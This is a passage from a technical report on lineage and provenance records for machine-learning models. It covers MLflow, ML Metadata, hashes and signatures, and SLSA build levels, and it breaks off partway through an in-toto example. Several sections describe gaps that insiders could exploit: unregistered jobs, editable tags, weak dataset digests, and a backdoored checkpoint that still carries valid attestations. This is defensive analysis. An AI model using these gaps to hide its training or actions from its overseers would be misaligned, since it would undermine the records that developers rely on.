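# Lineage Records and Supply-Chain Provenance for Machine-Learning Models

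## What a model's history consists of, and what a record of it can prove

The lineage of a machine-learning model is the chain of datasets, code, earlier models and training processes that led to it. Some organisations that train models record lineage in a database, called an experiment tracker or metadata store, that their researchers' programs fill in as they run. Some attach documents to the finished model: a signed account of how a training process produced it, a signature over its files, or an AI bill of materials (a structured inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system). Developers can use these records to look up what data a model learned from, or which other models descend from a faulty one.

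A record exists only if a person or a program made it, and in many of these systems the person at the developer who starts a training process also chooses whether to register it and what to write down. This raises the questions of what each kind of record proves about the models it covers and how complete the whole collection can be.

### From data to weights

A model consists of code, which specifies a sequence of computations, and weights, the numbers those computations use. To set the weights, a training program passes examples from a dataset through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, often over millions of steps. A person chooses settings beforehand, such as the number of steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints,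 so that a long run can resume after a crash.

A job is one execution of code on a computing cluster, such as a training process. An artifact is any stored input or output of a job, such as a dataset, a code package or a set of weights.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often fine-tune an existing checkpoint, called the parent, by training it further on a smaller dataset. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a general image-recognition model that a developer fine-tunes on medical scans to detect abnormalities in X-rays. The training data also has a history, because practitioners change it after collecting it by removing duplicates, filling in missing fields, adding labels or generating extra examples with another model.

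Some models have more than one parent. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one and so depends on both the larger model and the dataset of its outputs. It also describes merging, which averages or interpolates the weights of several checkpoints without further training. A model's history can therefore branch and rejoin, which a simple list of versions cannot represent.

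### The history as a graph

A graph can represent a model's history, with a node for every artifact and every job, an arrow into each job from everything it read, and an arrow out of the job to everything it wrote. In the running example, a developer has a base checkpoint B, a dataset D1 and a code version C.

```
B  + D1 + C   →  job 1  →  M1
M1 + D2 + C   →  job 2  →  M2
B  + ?        →  job 3  →  M3     (never registered)
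```

Job 1 trains B on D1 and produces the model M1. Job 2 continues from M1 on a second dataset, D2, and produces M2. Job 3 also starts from B and produces M3, but nobody registers M3, and no record lists the data or code the job used.

PROV is a web standard that provides a general vocabulary for graphs of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as having entities, activities and agents, joined by relations such as "used" and "was generated by". Artifacts are entities and jobs are activities. An agent is whoever or whatever carried out the work, such as a researcher or the service account a program runs under. Provenance is lineage plus information about which agent performed each step, often with a signature.

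People can trace the graph in both directions. Tracing backward from M2 leads to M1 and D2, then to B, D1 and C. Tracing forward from D1 leads to M1 and M2. Tracing forward from B should lead to all three models, but it leads to two because only jobs 1 and 2 are on record.

### Why developers keep these records

Debugging is the most common reason to trace a model's history. TensorFlow's *Better ML Engineering with ML Metadata* (2020), a tutorial for a library that stores lineage, describes a hypothetical team whose model sorts penguins into three species by their body measurements. The model performs badly on a larger dataset that includes other kinds of penguin, and the team has only the production model to start from. The tutorial shows how to trace the deployed copy back to the trained model, then to the training data, and finally to the training job.

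Reproducibility is a related reason to record lineage. Ad hoc changes to a dataset are easy to make and forget, and *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that they are often lost by the time someone tries to repeat the work, so the repetition drifts from the original. Lineage matters more for reproducing models than for reproducing ordinary software. A programmer who loses a build log can usually rebuild from the same source, but repeating a training job gives different weights, because the order in which processors schedule work varies and floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came about. This is true of the exact sequence of steps, but the weights themselves may offer evidence of whether two checkpoints are related at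 all.

Developers also need lineage for licences and for security. If the terms of D1 forbid commercial use, the company has to know that M2 inherits the problem through M1. If an attacker has been inside the training platform, the company has to know which models to examine and perhaps retrain. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 1,008 items of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. As Cesarano and Monperrus recount, nobody could do this systematically, because no software provided a forward trace from the dataset to the models derived from it.

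Nearly all of these uses assume a developer who wants an accurate record. TensorFlow's guide *ML Metadata* compares the library to logging in software development. In its worked example, the developer's own code records the dataset and the job, then links them with an event of type "declared input". This design is reasonable for a team tracking down its own bug, because the team gains nothing by misleading itself.

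### Hashes and signatures

Later kinds of record rely on two pieces of cryptography. One is a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any size and returns a short value of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, likens this value to a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same value, or work back from a value to a file that produces it. For SHA-256, a widely used function with a 256-bit output, IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* puts collision resistance at about 128 bits, so finding two such files would take on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts.

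In the example, a record that contains the hash of M1's weight file refers to exactly that file, because changing a single weight would give a different hash. If a record identifies the input D1 only by its storage path, someone can correct a few rows in place without changing the record. If the record also contains D1's hash, anyone who still has the file can detect the change. But a hash identifies only bytes, so nobody can tell from M1's hash alone that job 1 produced M1 or that B was its parent.

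A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, usually over a hash of the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature*, a properly implemented signature lets others verify who signed and that the data has not changed since, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact. The signature shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true. If an employee signs the claim that M2 came straight from B when its direct parent was M1, the signature will still verify as long as the key is good.

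### Four properties of a record

These cases call for a vocabulary that separates the ways in which a record can be good or bad.

**Coverage** is the share of executed jobs that have any record. An experiment tracker's entry for a job is called a run. Jobs 1 and 2 have runs and job 3 has none, so coverage is two thirds. The tracker alone shows two runs and two models, with no sign of job 3, so measuring coverage requires a count of jobs from another source, such as the system that allocates machines to them.

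**Field completeness** is the share of a job's real inputs and settings that its record lists. Suppose five mattered for job 1: B, D1, C, the learning rate and the number of steps. A record that lists only the first three has a field completeness of 60%. What to count is debatable, since the versions of the training framework, graphics-card driver and base software image also affect the weights. Common trackers handle dataset versions and settings well enough, but *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) points out that they were not designed to record preprocessing steps or the choice of input features. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that training often consists of ad hoc steps with no central configuration, and that many training libraries let users feed new data or code into a running job. A list of inputs made at the start of such a job would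 miss these additions.

**Accuracy** is whether the statements in the record are true. A record can contain errors even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Provenance Analysis*, Cheah and Plale (2012) warned that the link between an application and the tool recording its provenance may be unreliable, and that the resulting record can be ambiguous or wrong.

A record has **integrity** if no one can alter it after its creation without the change being detectable. A signature provides integrity for the text of a single record, but it does not reveal that a record has gone missing.

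A record can have any one of these properties without the other three. Job 3 has no run in the last three rows of the table, so coverage is incomplete in each.

| Property present | State of the records | What is wrong with them |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Jobs 1, 2 and 3 all have runs, each listing only a parent checkpoint; the run for job 3 gives M1 as the parent; any user can edit the entries | Data, code and settings are missing, the parent of M3 is false, and edits leave no trace |
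| Field completeness | The run for job 2 lists M1, D2, C and every setting, plus a dataset that the job never read; any user can edit it | The extra dataset is false, and edits leave no trace |
| Accuracy | The run for job 1 contains one true statement, that the job started from B; any user can edit it | D1, C and the settings are missing, and edits leave no trace |
| Integrity | A signed attestation gives B as the direct parent of M2 and lists nothing else | The parent is false, and M1, D2, C and the settings are missing |

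The bottom row is the easiest to overlook, because readers can mistake a valid signature for proof of everything it covers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a severe case in which an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster produces a checkpoint with a hidden backdoor and a valid chain of attestations. Repeating the training and getting different weights would not prove tampering, because an honest repetition would give different weights anyway. This complicates any attempt to treat training as a software build, since an independent party can sometimes rebuild an ordinary program and compare it bit for bit.

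### Declared, captured and enforced records

Much of a record's quality depends on why it was created. A declared record is one the user chose to write. A captured record is one the platform writes automatically. An enforced record must exist before the job or model can proceed.

The first two have older names. *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) distinguished "disclosed" provenance, which users or applications give to a storage system, from "observed" provenance, which a system derives by watching what programs do. Their prototype worked inside the operating system and recorded the files each process read, the libraries it loaded and the command that started it.

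Declared records carry more meaning, because the person making them knows that a group of file operations was one experiment. But they cover only what happens inside the tools that write them. Braun and colleagues imagine a biologist who "fixes" an input file outside the analysis software. The software's records then cannot explain why the same analysis of apparently the same file gives a new answer. Captured records would include the change. But the observing system may be unable to tell which events are relevant, so it records everything that might have mattered, and some of the resulting links are false. If job 1 opened an unrelated dataset to check its size, a captured record might list that dataset as an ancestor of M1. Braun and colleagues recommended combining the two kinds of record because they have different weaknesses.

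What happens when a record is missing depends on enforcement. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe giving each job a list of its inputs and outputs and running it in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else. They add that this works only if the organisation requires every workflow to run that way. Google already applies a related rule to production software through Binary Authorization for Borg, which lets only authorised programs run on Borg, its cluster manager. Google first conceived the system as a protection against insiders.

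An insider is a person, or an AI agent acting with staff permissions, who has legitimate access to the developer's systems, whatever their motive. A researcher who skips registration because a deadline is near leaves the same gap as one who doesn't want colleagues to know about M3, and nobody can tell from the tracker which reason applied. Chaudhuri and colleagues also count outside attackers who take over an employee's workstation and use that employee's privileges. These attackers aren't insiders, but a system that checks only permissions can't distinguish them from insiders. If all records are declared, whoever ran job 3 decides whether anyone else can learn that M3 came from B.

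## Experiment trackers and metadata stores: MLflow and ML Metadata

Researchers who record their own jobs usually use an experiment tracker. MLflow is an open-source tracker that a team can run on its own server or rent from a cloud company such as Databricks. ML Metadata (MLMD), the library in TensorFlow's penguin example, stores lineage as a graph of artifacts and jobs. Either could hold the whole history of M2. The researcher's script normally writes the entries in MLflow, while the system that runs the training pipeline usually writes them in MLMD.

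### MLflow's data model

MLflow's documentation defines a run as an execution of a piece of code. The software stores an entry about that execution. Each run belongs to an experiment, which groups the work on one task. The table lists the main objects, with examples from job 1.

| Object | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A group of runs and models for one task | `invoice-models` |
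| Run | An identifier, the user, start and end times, a status | `train-M1` |
| Parameter | A name and a value, both text | `learning_rate` = 0.0001 |
| Metric | A number with a step and a time; MLflow keeps all earlier values | `val_loss` at step 20,000 |
| Tag | A name and a text value, one value at a time | `parent_checkpoint` = B |
| Dataset input | A name, a digest (a short hash), a source, and sometimes column types and row counts | D1 |
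| LoggedModel | One saved checkpoint with its own identifier | M1 |
| Registered model | A named series of model versions | `invoice-reader`, version 1 |

MLflow 3 introduced the LoggedModel, which MLflow's maintainers presented as a move away from organising everything around runs. Earlier versions filed a saved model under the run that made it and identified it by the run identifier and a file path. Giving each model its own identifier helps with lineage because one job often saves many checkpoints. In MLflow's example, a script trains for 100 epochs (passes through the dataset) and logs a checkpoint every ten, producing ten LoggedModels in one run. If someone later fine-tunes the fourth, a record can give that checkpoint's identifier. A script can also attach each metric to the checkpoint and dataset it describes.

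A LoggedModel can be an input to a run as well as an output. Databricks' *Track and compare models using MLflow Logged Models* explains that a search by model identifier returns both the runs that produced the model and the runs that used it. If job 1's run lists M1 as an output and job 2's run lists it as an input, one search finds the link from M1 to M2. Databricks' example of a run with a model as input is an evaluation of an existing model. A training job that reads M1's weights directly from storage does so without calling MLflow, so the link is missing unless somebody adds it.

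MLflow also has "parent runs", which group several child runs, for instance one for each learning rate a researcher wants to compare. They are unrelated to parent checkpoints, so a lineage search that followed these links would find jobs that someone launched together, which need not share any weights.

The model registry is a separate catalogue that contains only the models a team has decided to name and version, so it is smaller than the collection of runs. Registering M1 as version 1 of `invoice-reader` gives colleagues a stable name for loading it. The registry requires a database behind the tracker, whereas runs alone can be stored in ordinary files.

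### A training script, call by call

The following script trains M1 and records the job in MLflow. The functions `load_rows`, `train` and `evaluate` stand for the team's own code.

```
import mlflow, mlflow.data, mlflow.pytorch

mlflow.set_tracking_uri(TEAM_SERVER)                            # 1
mlflow.set_experiment("invoice-models")                         # 2
rows = load_rows("/data/d1.csv")

with mlflow.start_run(run_name="train-M1"):                     # 3
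    mlflow.log_params({"learning_rate": 1e-4, "steps": 20000})  # 4
    mlflow.set_tag("parent_checkpoint", "B")                    # 5
    d1 = mlflow.data.from_pandas(rows, source="/data/d1.csv", name="D1")
    mlflow.log_input(d1, context="training")                    # 6

    model = train("/models/B", rows, learning_rate=1e-4, steps=20000)

    mlflow.log_metric("val_loss", evaluate(model), step=20000)  # 7
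    mlflow.pytorch.log_model(model, name="M1", step=20000)      # 8
```

Call 1 selects the team's server. Without it or an equivalent setting in the job's environment, MLflow writes to a directory on the machine where the job runs, a default it recommends for people working alone. The job then has a run, but colleagues won't find it on the team's server, and if the machine is temporary, the record may disappear with its disk. Any coverage figure therefore depends on which store one counts.

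Call 2 selects the experiment, creating it if it does not exist. Call 3 opens the run, and MLflow records the run's identifier, start time, user and source file name. It also generates a name for the run if the script gives none. MLflow closes the run when the indented block ends, even if it ends in an error, so a job that crashes after call 3 still leaves an entry.

Call 4 records the settings, which also appear in the line that trains the model. If a researcher raises the number of steps in the training line but forgets to update call 4, the run will contain a false value, because MLflow cannot compare the two lines.

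Recording the parent checkpoint depends more on the user. MLflow's automatic tags cover the user, source file, code version, software image and parent run, but not a parent checkpoint. The researcher invented the tag in call 5, and a colleague might name it differently or leave it out. The letter B is also only a label, since the tag contains neither a hash of the weights nor a LoggedModel identifier.

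Call 6 attaches the dataset. Call 7 records a result, and call 8 uploads the weights and creates the LoggedModel.

| Field in the run for job 1 | Where the value comes from | If the script leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, user, times, file name | MLflow, once a run exists | MLflow still fills them in |
| Code version | MLflow, from the code repository, under certain conditions | The same |
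| Learning rate and steps | The script | Missing |
| Parent checkpoint B | The script, under a name the researcher chose | Missing |
| Name and source of D1 | The script | MLflow makes up a name and gives the calling code as the source |
| Digest of D1 | MLflow, unless the script supplies one | MLflow computes it |
| M1 | The script | No LoggedModel, though the weights may exist elsewhere |

The entries for D1 assume that the script makes call 6. Without that call, the run lists no dataset unless automatic logging adds one.

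Automatic logging removes some of this work. If a script uses a supported library, such as scikit-learn, XGBoost, PyTorch or Keras, calling `mlflow.autolog()` before training records parameters, metrics and models without further logging calls. In MLflow's example, a developer trains a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) this way, and the resulting run contains the number of trees, the maximum depth and the number of features per split. MLflow takes these values from the library during training, which avoids the double entry in call 4.

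Automatic logging therefore mixes two kinds of record. MLflow captures the values, but the job has a run only because somebody put that line in the script. A company that writes its own training loop outside the supported libraries has to add explicit calls or build its own integration.

If a script makes no MLflow call, as with job 3, MLflow stores nothing about the job. A single logging call outside an existing run creates a new one.

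### How MLflow identifies code and data

For the code version, MLflow relies on Git, which saves successive versions of code as commits, each identified by a hash. According to its documentation, MLflow tags the run with the current commit if the user starts the code as a Python script or as an MLflow Project, a packaged job with a defined starting point and software environment. MLflow does not log the commit if the code runs in a notebook, an interactive document in which researchers run code piece by piece. Much exploratory work happens in notebooks, so the code version may be missing for jobs that nobody planned in advance.

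A commit hash can also be misleading. Suppose a researcher changes how `train` shuffles the data and starts job 1 without committing the change. The run will carry the hash of the last commit, and anyone who checks out that commit will get code that job 1 did not run. The automatic run tags have no field for uncommitted changes.

MLflow 3.4 introduced an experimental function that records uncommitted code changes. According to MLflow, the function stores the branch, the commit, whether uncommitted changes exist, and a line-by-line list of those changes. It is meant to track versions of applications that call language models, and developers have to enable it in their code. It attaches the information to a LoggedModel that represents the application, so it does not add uncommitted changes to the record of an ordinary training run.

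Users may still be able to edit fields that software fills in by default. Databricks' *Track versions & environments* explains how users can replace the automatically captured source name in traces, which are MLflow's records of individual requests to an application. Whether such a field counts as captured or declared then depends on whether anyone replaced the default value.

MLflow computes a dataset's digest in one of three ways. For ordinary tables and arrays, it uses the data's content and structure. For a `MetaDataset`, which describes data that MLflow never loads, it uses only the name, source and column types. For the tables it builds to evaluate models, it hashes a sample of rows when the table is large.

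The differences determine what a matching digest proves. If someone replaces the file behind a `MetaDataset` without changing its address, the digest stays the same because MLflow never reads the file. The documentation recommends this type for very large datasets and those with restricted access. An outside reviewer would most want to confirm the exact content of these same datasets. For large evaluation tables, MLflow's source code computes the digest using rows from the beginning and end, so editing a row in the middle might not change it.

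Even a digest of the full content is weaker than the hashes in the previous section. The example in MLflow's documentation, `2a1e42c4`, has eight hexadecimal digits, which allow about 4.3 billion different values. That is enough for a team to check whether two runs used the same version of D1. It would be poor evidence in a dispute, because an ordinary computer could produce a deliberate match, which it could not do for a full SHA-256 value. MLflow's source code for handling tables from pandas, a common data-analysis library, also computes a digest only if the user has not supplied one, so a digest in a run may be one that the script's author typed in.

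The source field also has a limit that Databricks' *Log Inputs* warns about: it may not reproduce the dataset exactly if the user transformed the data before passing it to MLflow. If `load_rows` in the script above dropped incomplete invoices, for example, the digest would describe the filtered rows while the source pointed to the unfiltered file. Finally, call 6 and the `train` line are independent. The run shows that the script gave D1 to MLflow, but a reader has to trust that the script also gave D1, and nothing else, to the training function.

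### Who can edit or delete a run

An MLflow server requires users to log in only if an administrator starts it with the authentication option. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, every user then gets READ permission by default, so they can see other people's runs but not change them. Any user can create an experiment and automatically receives MANAGE permission on it, the highest level. Creating or editing a run requires EDIT permission on its experiment, and deleting a run requires MANAGE. The researcher who set up `invoice-models` can therefore typically edit and delete every run in it.

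In MLflow, logging a metric, setting a tag and deleting a tag all require EDIT permission, so any researcher who can add information to a run can also change its tags later. Tags are the most exposed part of the record because each holds a single value. If someone changes `parent_checkpoint` from B to C, the run shows only C.

MLflow's permission system has since become more fine-grained. *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes roles, which administrators define once and assign to many users. From version 3.17, an administrator can set permissions on runs separately from permissions on the experiment that contains them, so that a user can edit an experiment's description but only read its runs. These grants apply to all runs at once, and the server rejects a grant for a single run, so an administrator cannot use one to make the run behind a released model read-only while keeping the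 rest of the experiment editable.

Deletion is partly reversible, since MLflow has a function for restoring deleted runs, which requires the same permission as deleting them. Hosted versions can preserve more evidence. Microsoft's documentation of Databricks' system tables lists a column for when a user deleted an experiment, so an administrator can see that it once existed.

These controls protect the tracker's entries but may not cover the weights. MLflow keeps entries in a backend store, usually a database, and large files in an artifact store, which can be ordinary cloud storage. If a team lets its jobs read and write that storage directly instead of through the tracking server, storage permissions determine who can replace M1's weight file, regardless of MLflow's permissions for the run.

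### MLMD's data model

MLflow organizes its records around runs and attaches other information to them, whereas ML Metadata (MLMD) uses a graph. TensorFlow's guide defines a small set of objects for building that graph.

An **artifact** in MLMD is an entry for a dataset, model or other stored item, with a type, a storage path and any properties the developer defined for that type. An **execution** is an entry for one step of a workflow, such as job 1, with its settings and state. An **event** connects one artifact to one execution, and its type shows whether the artifact was an input or an output.

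A **context** groups related artifacts and executions, such as those in one project or pipeline run, and can hold shared details such as the project's owner. MLMD links an artifact to a context with an **attribution** and an execution to a context with an **association**. Contexts serve roughly the same purpose as MLflow's experiments. Tracing ancestry uses only events, not contexts.

Developers decide which properties each type has. The guide's example dataset has a path, a day and a split (such as "train") but no hash of its contents, so a store that followed the example would not detect in-place edits to D1. Developers can easily add a hash property, but they have to think of it and write the code that computes the value.

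For the running example, MLMD would contain six artifacts, two executions and eight events.

| Execution | Input events | Output event |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | B, D1, C | M1 |
| Job 2 | M1, D2, C | M2 |

### Tracing M2 back to D1 and B

Suppose M2 misreads dates on invoices and a colleague wants to know which data it was trained on. TensorFlow's tutorial uses a short function for this kind of search, which finds an artifact's immediate parents. The steps below apply it repeatedly to M2.

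1. Look up all events that involve M2 and keep those of type "output". There is one, and it belongs to job 2.
2. Look up all events that involve job 2 and keep those of type "input". They lead to M1, D2 and C, which are the immediate parents of M2.
3. Look up all events that involve M1. There are two, because M1 came out of job 1 and went into job 2. Keeping only the output event leads back to job 1. Following the other would lead forward to job 2 again.
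4. Look up the input events of job 1. They lead to B, D1 and C.
5. Look up the events for B and D1. Neither has an output event, so the search ends.

The colleague now has both datasets and the original checkpoint. Reversing the filters gives the forward search from D1.

When the search ends at an artifact with no output event, the graph doesn't show whether the artifact came from outside or nobody recorded its origin. B has no output event because another organisation trained it, but M3 would look the same if somebody added it to the store today without an entry for job 3. A reader who then found no parents for M3 could conclude only that the store has no record of them.

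A search also depends on consistent event types. The tutorial's function keeps only `INPUT` and `OUTPUT` events, whereas the worked example in TensorFlow's guide writes `DECLARED_INPUT` and `DECLARED_OUTPUT` events. A team that copied its logging code from the guide and its search function from the tutorial would record every event but find no parents for M2.

### Capture inside a pipeline

Few people write MLMD entries by hand. The library is part of TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's system for production pipelines. A developer connects ready-made steps, such as importing data, training a model, checking it and deploying it, and TFX runs them. Because the developer specifies the connections in advance, for instance that the training step takes the output of the import step, TFX can create the executions, artifacts and events itself. In the tutorial, running the pipeline is enough to fill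 the database.

A researcher who trains M1 in a TFX pipeline gets a record automatically, and leaving the job out of the database would take extra effort. If job 3 ran in the same pipeline, M3 would have a recorded parent. But if the researcher started job 3 as an ordinary script on the same cluster, TFX would not be involved, so MLMD would have no entry for it.

The record can also be incomplete inside the pipeline. The tutorial's training step calls a user-written Python function, and TFX gives this function the paths of the files to train on. The events record what TFX supplied, so if the function also loaded a word list from elsewhere, the events would be accurate but would omit that file. Discovering it would take evidence from outside the pipeline, such as the storage system's access logs.

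Unlike a tracker call, a pipeline can control the data it describes. TFX often makes its own copy of each batch of data before using it, so that later changes at the source do not affect the copy. Measurements at Google showed that this copying takes a good deal of computing time.

### Google's production pipelines in 2021

*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed the MLMD records of 3,000 TFX pipelines at Google. The pipelines trained more than 450,000 models over about four months. Their graphs contained 7.7 million executions and 20 million artifacts, and the largest pipeline had 6,953 nodes. The pipelines belonged to hundreds of teams working on products such as advertising, video recommendation and maps. The study reflects an earlier period of machine-learning practice. About a third of the training executions used methods other than neural networks,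 such as linear models and decision trees, and the pipelines trained their models on streams of fresh product data, whereas today's language-model developers often fine-tune a general checkpoint.

In these records, production pipelines were active for 36 days on average. Most trained about one model a day, but a few trained hundreds, so the average was seven. On average, about 65% of the data batches used by either of two consecutive models in a pipeline were used by both. Xin and colleagues attributed much of this overlap to teams training several variants on the same data to compare them. The training code was identical in about 85% of consecutive pairs of models.

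Successive models shared data and sometimes weights, so the graph of a long-running pipeline often formed a single connected component. To study individual models, Xin and colleagues divided it into "model graphlets". Each contained one training execution, the steps that prepared its data, the checks on that data, and the later steps that validated or deployed the model. They cut the link between two models when the first served as the starting point for the second, which they called warm-starting. A graphlet therefore describes how a team produced a single model but leaves out part of its ancestry. Under the same rule, M2's graphlet would contain D2 and job 2, and someone tracing M2's exposure to D1 would have to restore the link to M1.

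About 80% of the trained models were never deployed. Some had failed a quality check, and others had not improved on the model already in use. Xin and colleagues treated most of this training as wasted computing, but noted that an undeployed model may have been the starting point for a deployed one. Pipelines that used this technique, called warm-starting, accounted for 9% of all the models. A registry that holds only deployed models would omit these ancestors, even though some of what they learned may persist in the models customers use.

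Careful capture takes computing time. Data import used about 22% of all computing time, partly because of the copies TFX made, while training used less than a third. The records were also useful for more than debugging. Xin and colleagues used them to train a classifier that predicted, from a pipeline's history and early steps, whether a model would reach deployment. They estimated that skipping the unpromising jobs could save half of the wasted computing without delaying any deployment. This would have been difficult with declared records, because teams would have described their jobs differently and left some out.

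Xin and colleagues studied only TFX pipelines that had trained at least one model and deployed at least one. The study therefore omits Google researchers who trained models outside TFX in those months, and it does not show what share of Google's jobs ran on the platform. The 450,000 models do show that automatic capture works at a large scale for teams that have adopted TFX. The corpus held summary statistics for each batch of training data but not the data itself, which Google might have kept separate for privacy reasons. The statistics were enough to compare batches but not to inspect their contents.

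### Trackers in use today

MLMD's design has spread beyond TFX. Kubeflow Pipelines, open-source software for running machine-learning workflows on a cluster, adopted MLMD as its store, and Google's Vertex AI cloud platform offers a metadata service that uses the same concepts. *Metadata Service to Enable Display of Rich Artifacts in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Alfred, Dournov and colleagues, 2020) had described a service of this kind for cloud pipelines, with typed artifacts and a dashboard that displays the workflow as a graph. TensorFlow's guide does not give MLMD's maintenance status, so a team that wants to build on the library should check how active its development is.

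MLflow is changing quickly. Its documentation already covers the permission features of version 3.17, and version 3.13 removed the older permission functions without a transition period when it moved to roles. Teams that keep lineage for years have to allow for such changes, because their run records may outlast the software that wrote them.

Commercial trackers can also change owners. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, bought the tracker maker Weights & Biases in 2025. On 3 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a definitive agreement to acquire neptune.ai. OpenAI's researchers already used Neptune's tracker to compare thousands of runs and examine measurements from individual layers of a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company planned to integrate Neptune's tools deep into its training systems. The companies did not disclose the price, but TechInformed cited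 a report in The Information that it was slightly less than $400 million in stock.

Because of the purchase, Neptune's other customers would lose its standalone services, both hosted and self-hosted, by 5 March 2026, according to its *Press Kit*. Neptune offered export tools and stopped adding features. Customers who had kept the only record of a model's parents in Neptune had about three months to move it.

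The announcement is rare direct evidence of which tracker a leading AI developer uses. It describes the tool as a way to monitor training and find problems, but doesn't mention parent checkpoints, datasets or whether every job must have a run. OpenAI may well have rules about these, but its use of a tracker doesn't establish that it does.

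## Signed build provenance: SLSA and in-toto applied to training

Anyone who relies on M2's run in MLflow has to trust the script that filled it in and every colleague who can edit it. Ordinary software has a similar weakness, because a customer who downloads a program cannot tell whether the company compiled it from the code its engineers reviewed or from an altered copy. One remedy is to have the build system, rather than the programmer, write and sign a record of how it compiled the program.

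SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for accounts of this kind. Google derived it in 2021 from its own controls on production software, as Chaudhuri and colleagues recount, and soon handed it to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Version 1.2 mainly concerns software but can cover any artifact, including a file of weights. Its two tracks are Build, which covers how a system turned inputs into an output, and Source, which covers how people changed the code beforehand.

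### The build model

In SLSA, a build is any process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts, so a training job counts as one. The specification assumes a platform with many users, called tenants. In the running example, the researcher who launches job 2 is a tenant, and the platform is the training cluster plus the software and people that run it.

A build proceeds in four steps.

1. The tenant requests a build and supplies its external parameters, which are the choices that come from outside the platform, such as the code to execute and the name of a dataset.
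2. The control plane reads these parameters, fetches the first inputs and sets up a build environment, meaning the machine or machines that will do the work. Administrators manage the control plane, and tenants should have no power over it.
3. The tenant's own steps execute inside the environment. They can do anything, including fetch more inputs, and they produce the outputs.
4. From level 2 upwards, the control plane writes and signs the provenance.

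In job 2, the training script belongs to step 3, but step 4 produces the record of the job. In MLflow, a single script both trains the model and describes the training. The drawback of separating the two is that the control plane can record what the researcher requested and which files it fetched itself, but much less of what the script does afterwards.

SLSA treats tenants as untrusted and administrators as trusted. An administrator may be able to execute code on the platform, log in to build environments and read the signing keys. Employees of the same company can hold either role, so SLSA's protection against an insider depends on which role the insider has.

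### Build levels 0 to 3

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | The platform automatically generates provenance that identifies the output by its hash | Against mistakes, such as a release from a commit that is missing from the official repository |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance itself | Against tampering after the build |
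| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the tenant's steps | Against tampering during the build |

M3 is at level 0 because it has no provenance. Level 1 offers no protection against an insider either, because its provenance may be unsigned and incomplete. The specification calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 1 provenance does help a team identify which commit it released.

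At level 2, a researcher can no longer write the provenance by hand on a workstation. The platform must have some control to keep tenants from tampering with the provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for that control and states that an attack may be easy. The protection is mostly deterrence, because forgery takes a deliberate act. According to the specification, this should discourage people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. This reasoning does not carry over well to an AI agent with staff permissions, because it does not face the same risks.

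Level 3 is meant to stop a tenant who is willing to attack. The control plane must generate or verify every provenance field except the names and hashes of the outputs. One build must not be able to change another, even within the same project, and the tenant's steps must have no access to the signing key. According to the specification, these requirements prevent tampering during the build by insiders, people with stolen credentials and other tenants.

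These protections restrict researchers, not the people who operate the platform. Under the specification, level 3 does not cover compromise of the platform itself, "such as by a malicious insider". Readers of the provenance have to decide whether they trust the operator. The specification suggests questions for them to ask, including how many employees have privileged access, whether two people have to approve its use, and whether the control plane can ever complete a build without generating provenance. A signature on an individual statement cannot answer the last question, because it does not show whether other builds lack provenance. An operator can publish its own answers or hire an auditor, though the evidence an auditor reviews may stay private.

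### The Source track

A platform can accurately record that it executed harmful code. The Source track therefore covers how the code got into the repository. At level 1, the organisation uses version control. At level 2, the repository keeps a history that nobody can rewrite and issues signed evidence about each new revision. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules on chosen branches (separate lines of development within a repository), such as requiring every change to pass certain tests.

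Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, which makes it harder for one insider to alter the training code unnoticed. It does not protect against two colleagues who collude, or a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. An organisation may exempt an automated account, called a "trusted robot", from two-person review, but only if no single person can influence its identity or code alone. An AI coding agent that takes its instructions from one researcher would be hard to classify as a trusted robot.

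The Source track could cover C, the training code in the example. It suits D2 less well, because SLSA reserves the word "source" for artifacts that people wrote or reviewed directly. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that training datasets are large and may change often, so human review after every change can be too expensive or impossible. In SLSA's terms, D2 is a dependency, and the process that cleaned it is a separate build. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend storing cleaned data as a separate dataset with its own provenance document, linked to the original data.

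### An in-toto statement for M2

SLSA specifies the contents of provenance and recommends writing it in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about the steps of software production. In this format, an outer envelope carries the signature and contains a statement. The statement identifies one or more artifacts (the subject) and makes claims about them (the predicate).

Here is a shortened statement for job 2, without its envelope. Real statements use 64-digit hexadecimal hashes and full web addresses as identifiers.

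```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "M2", "digest": { "sha256": "5e1f..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
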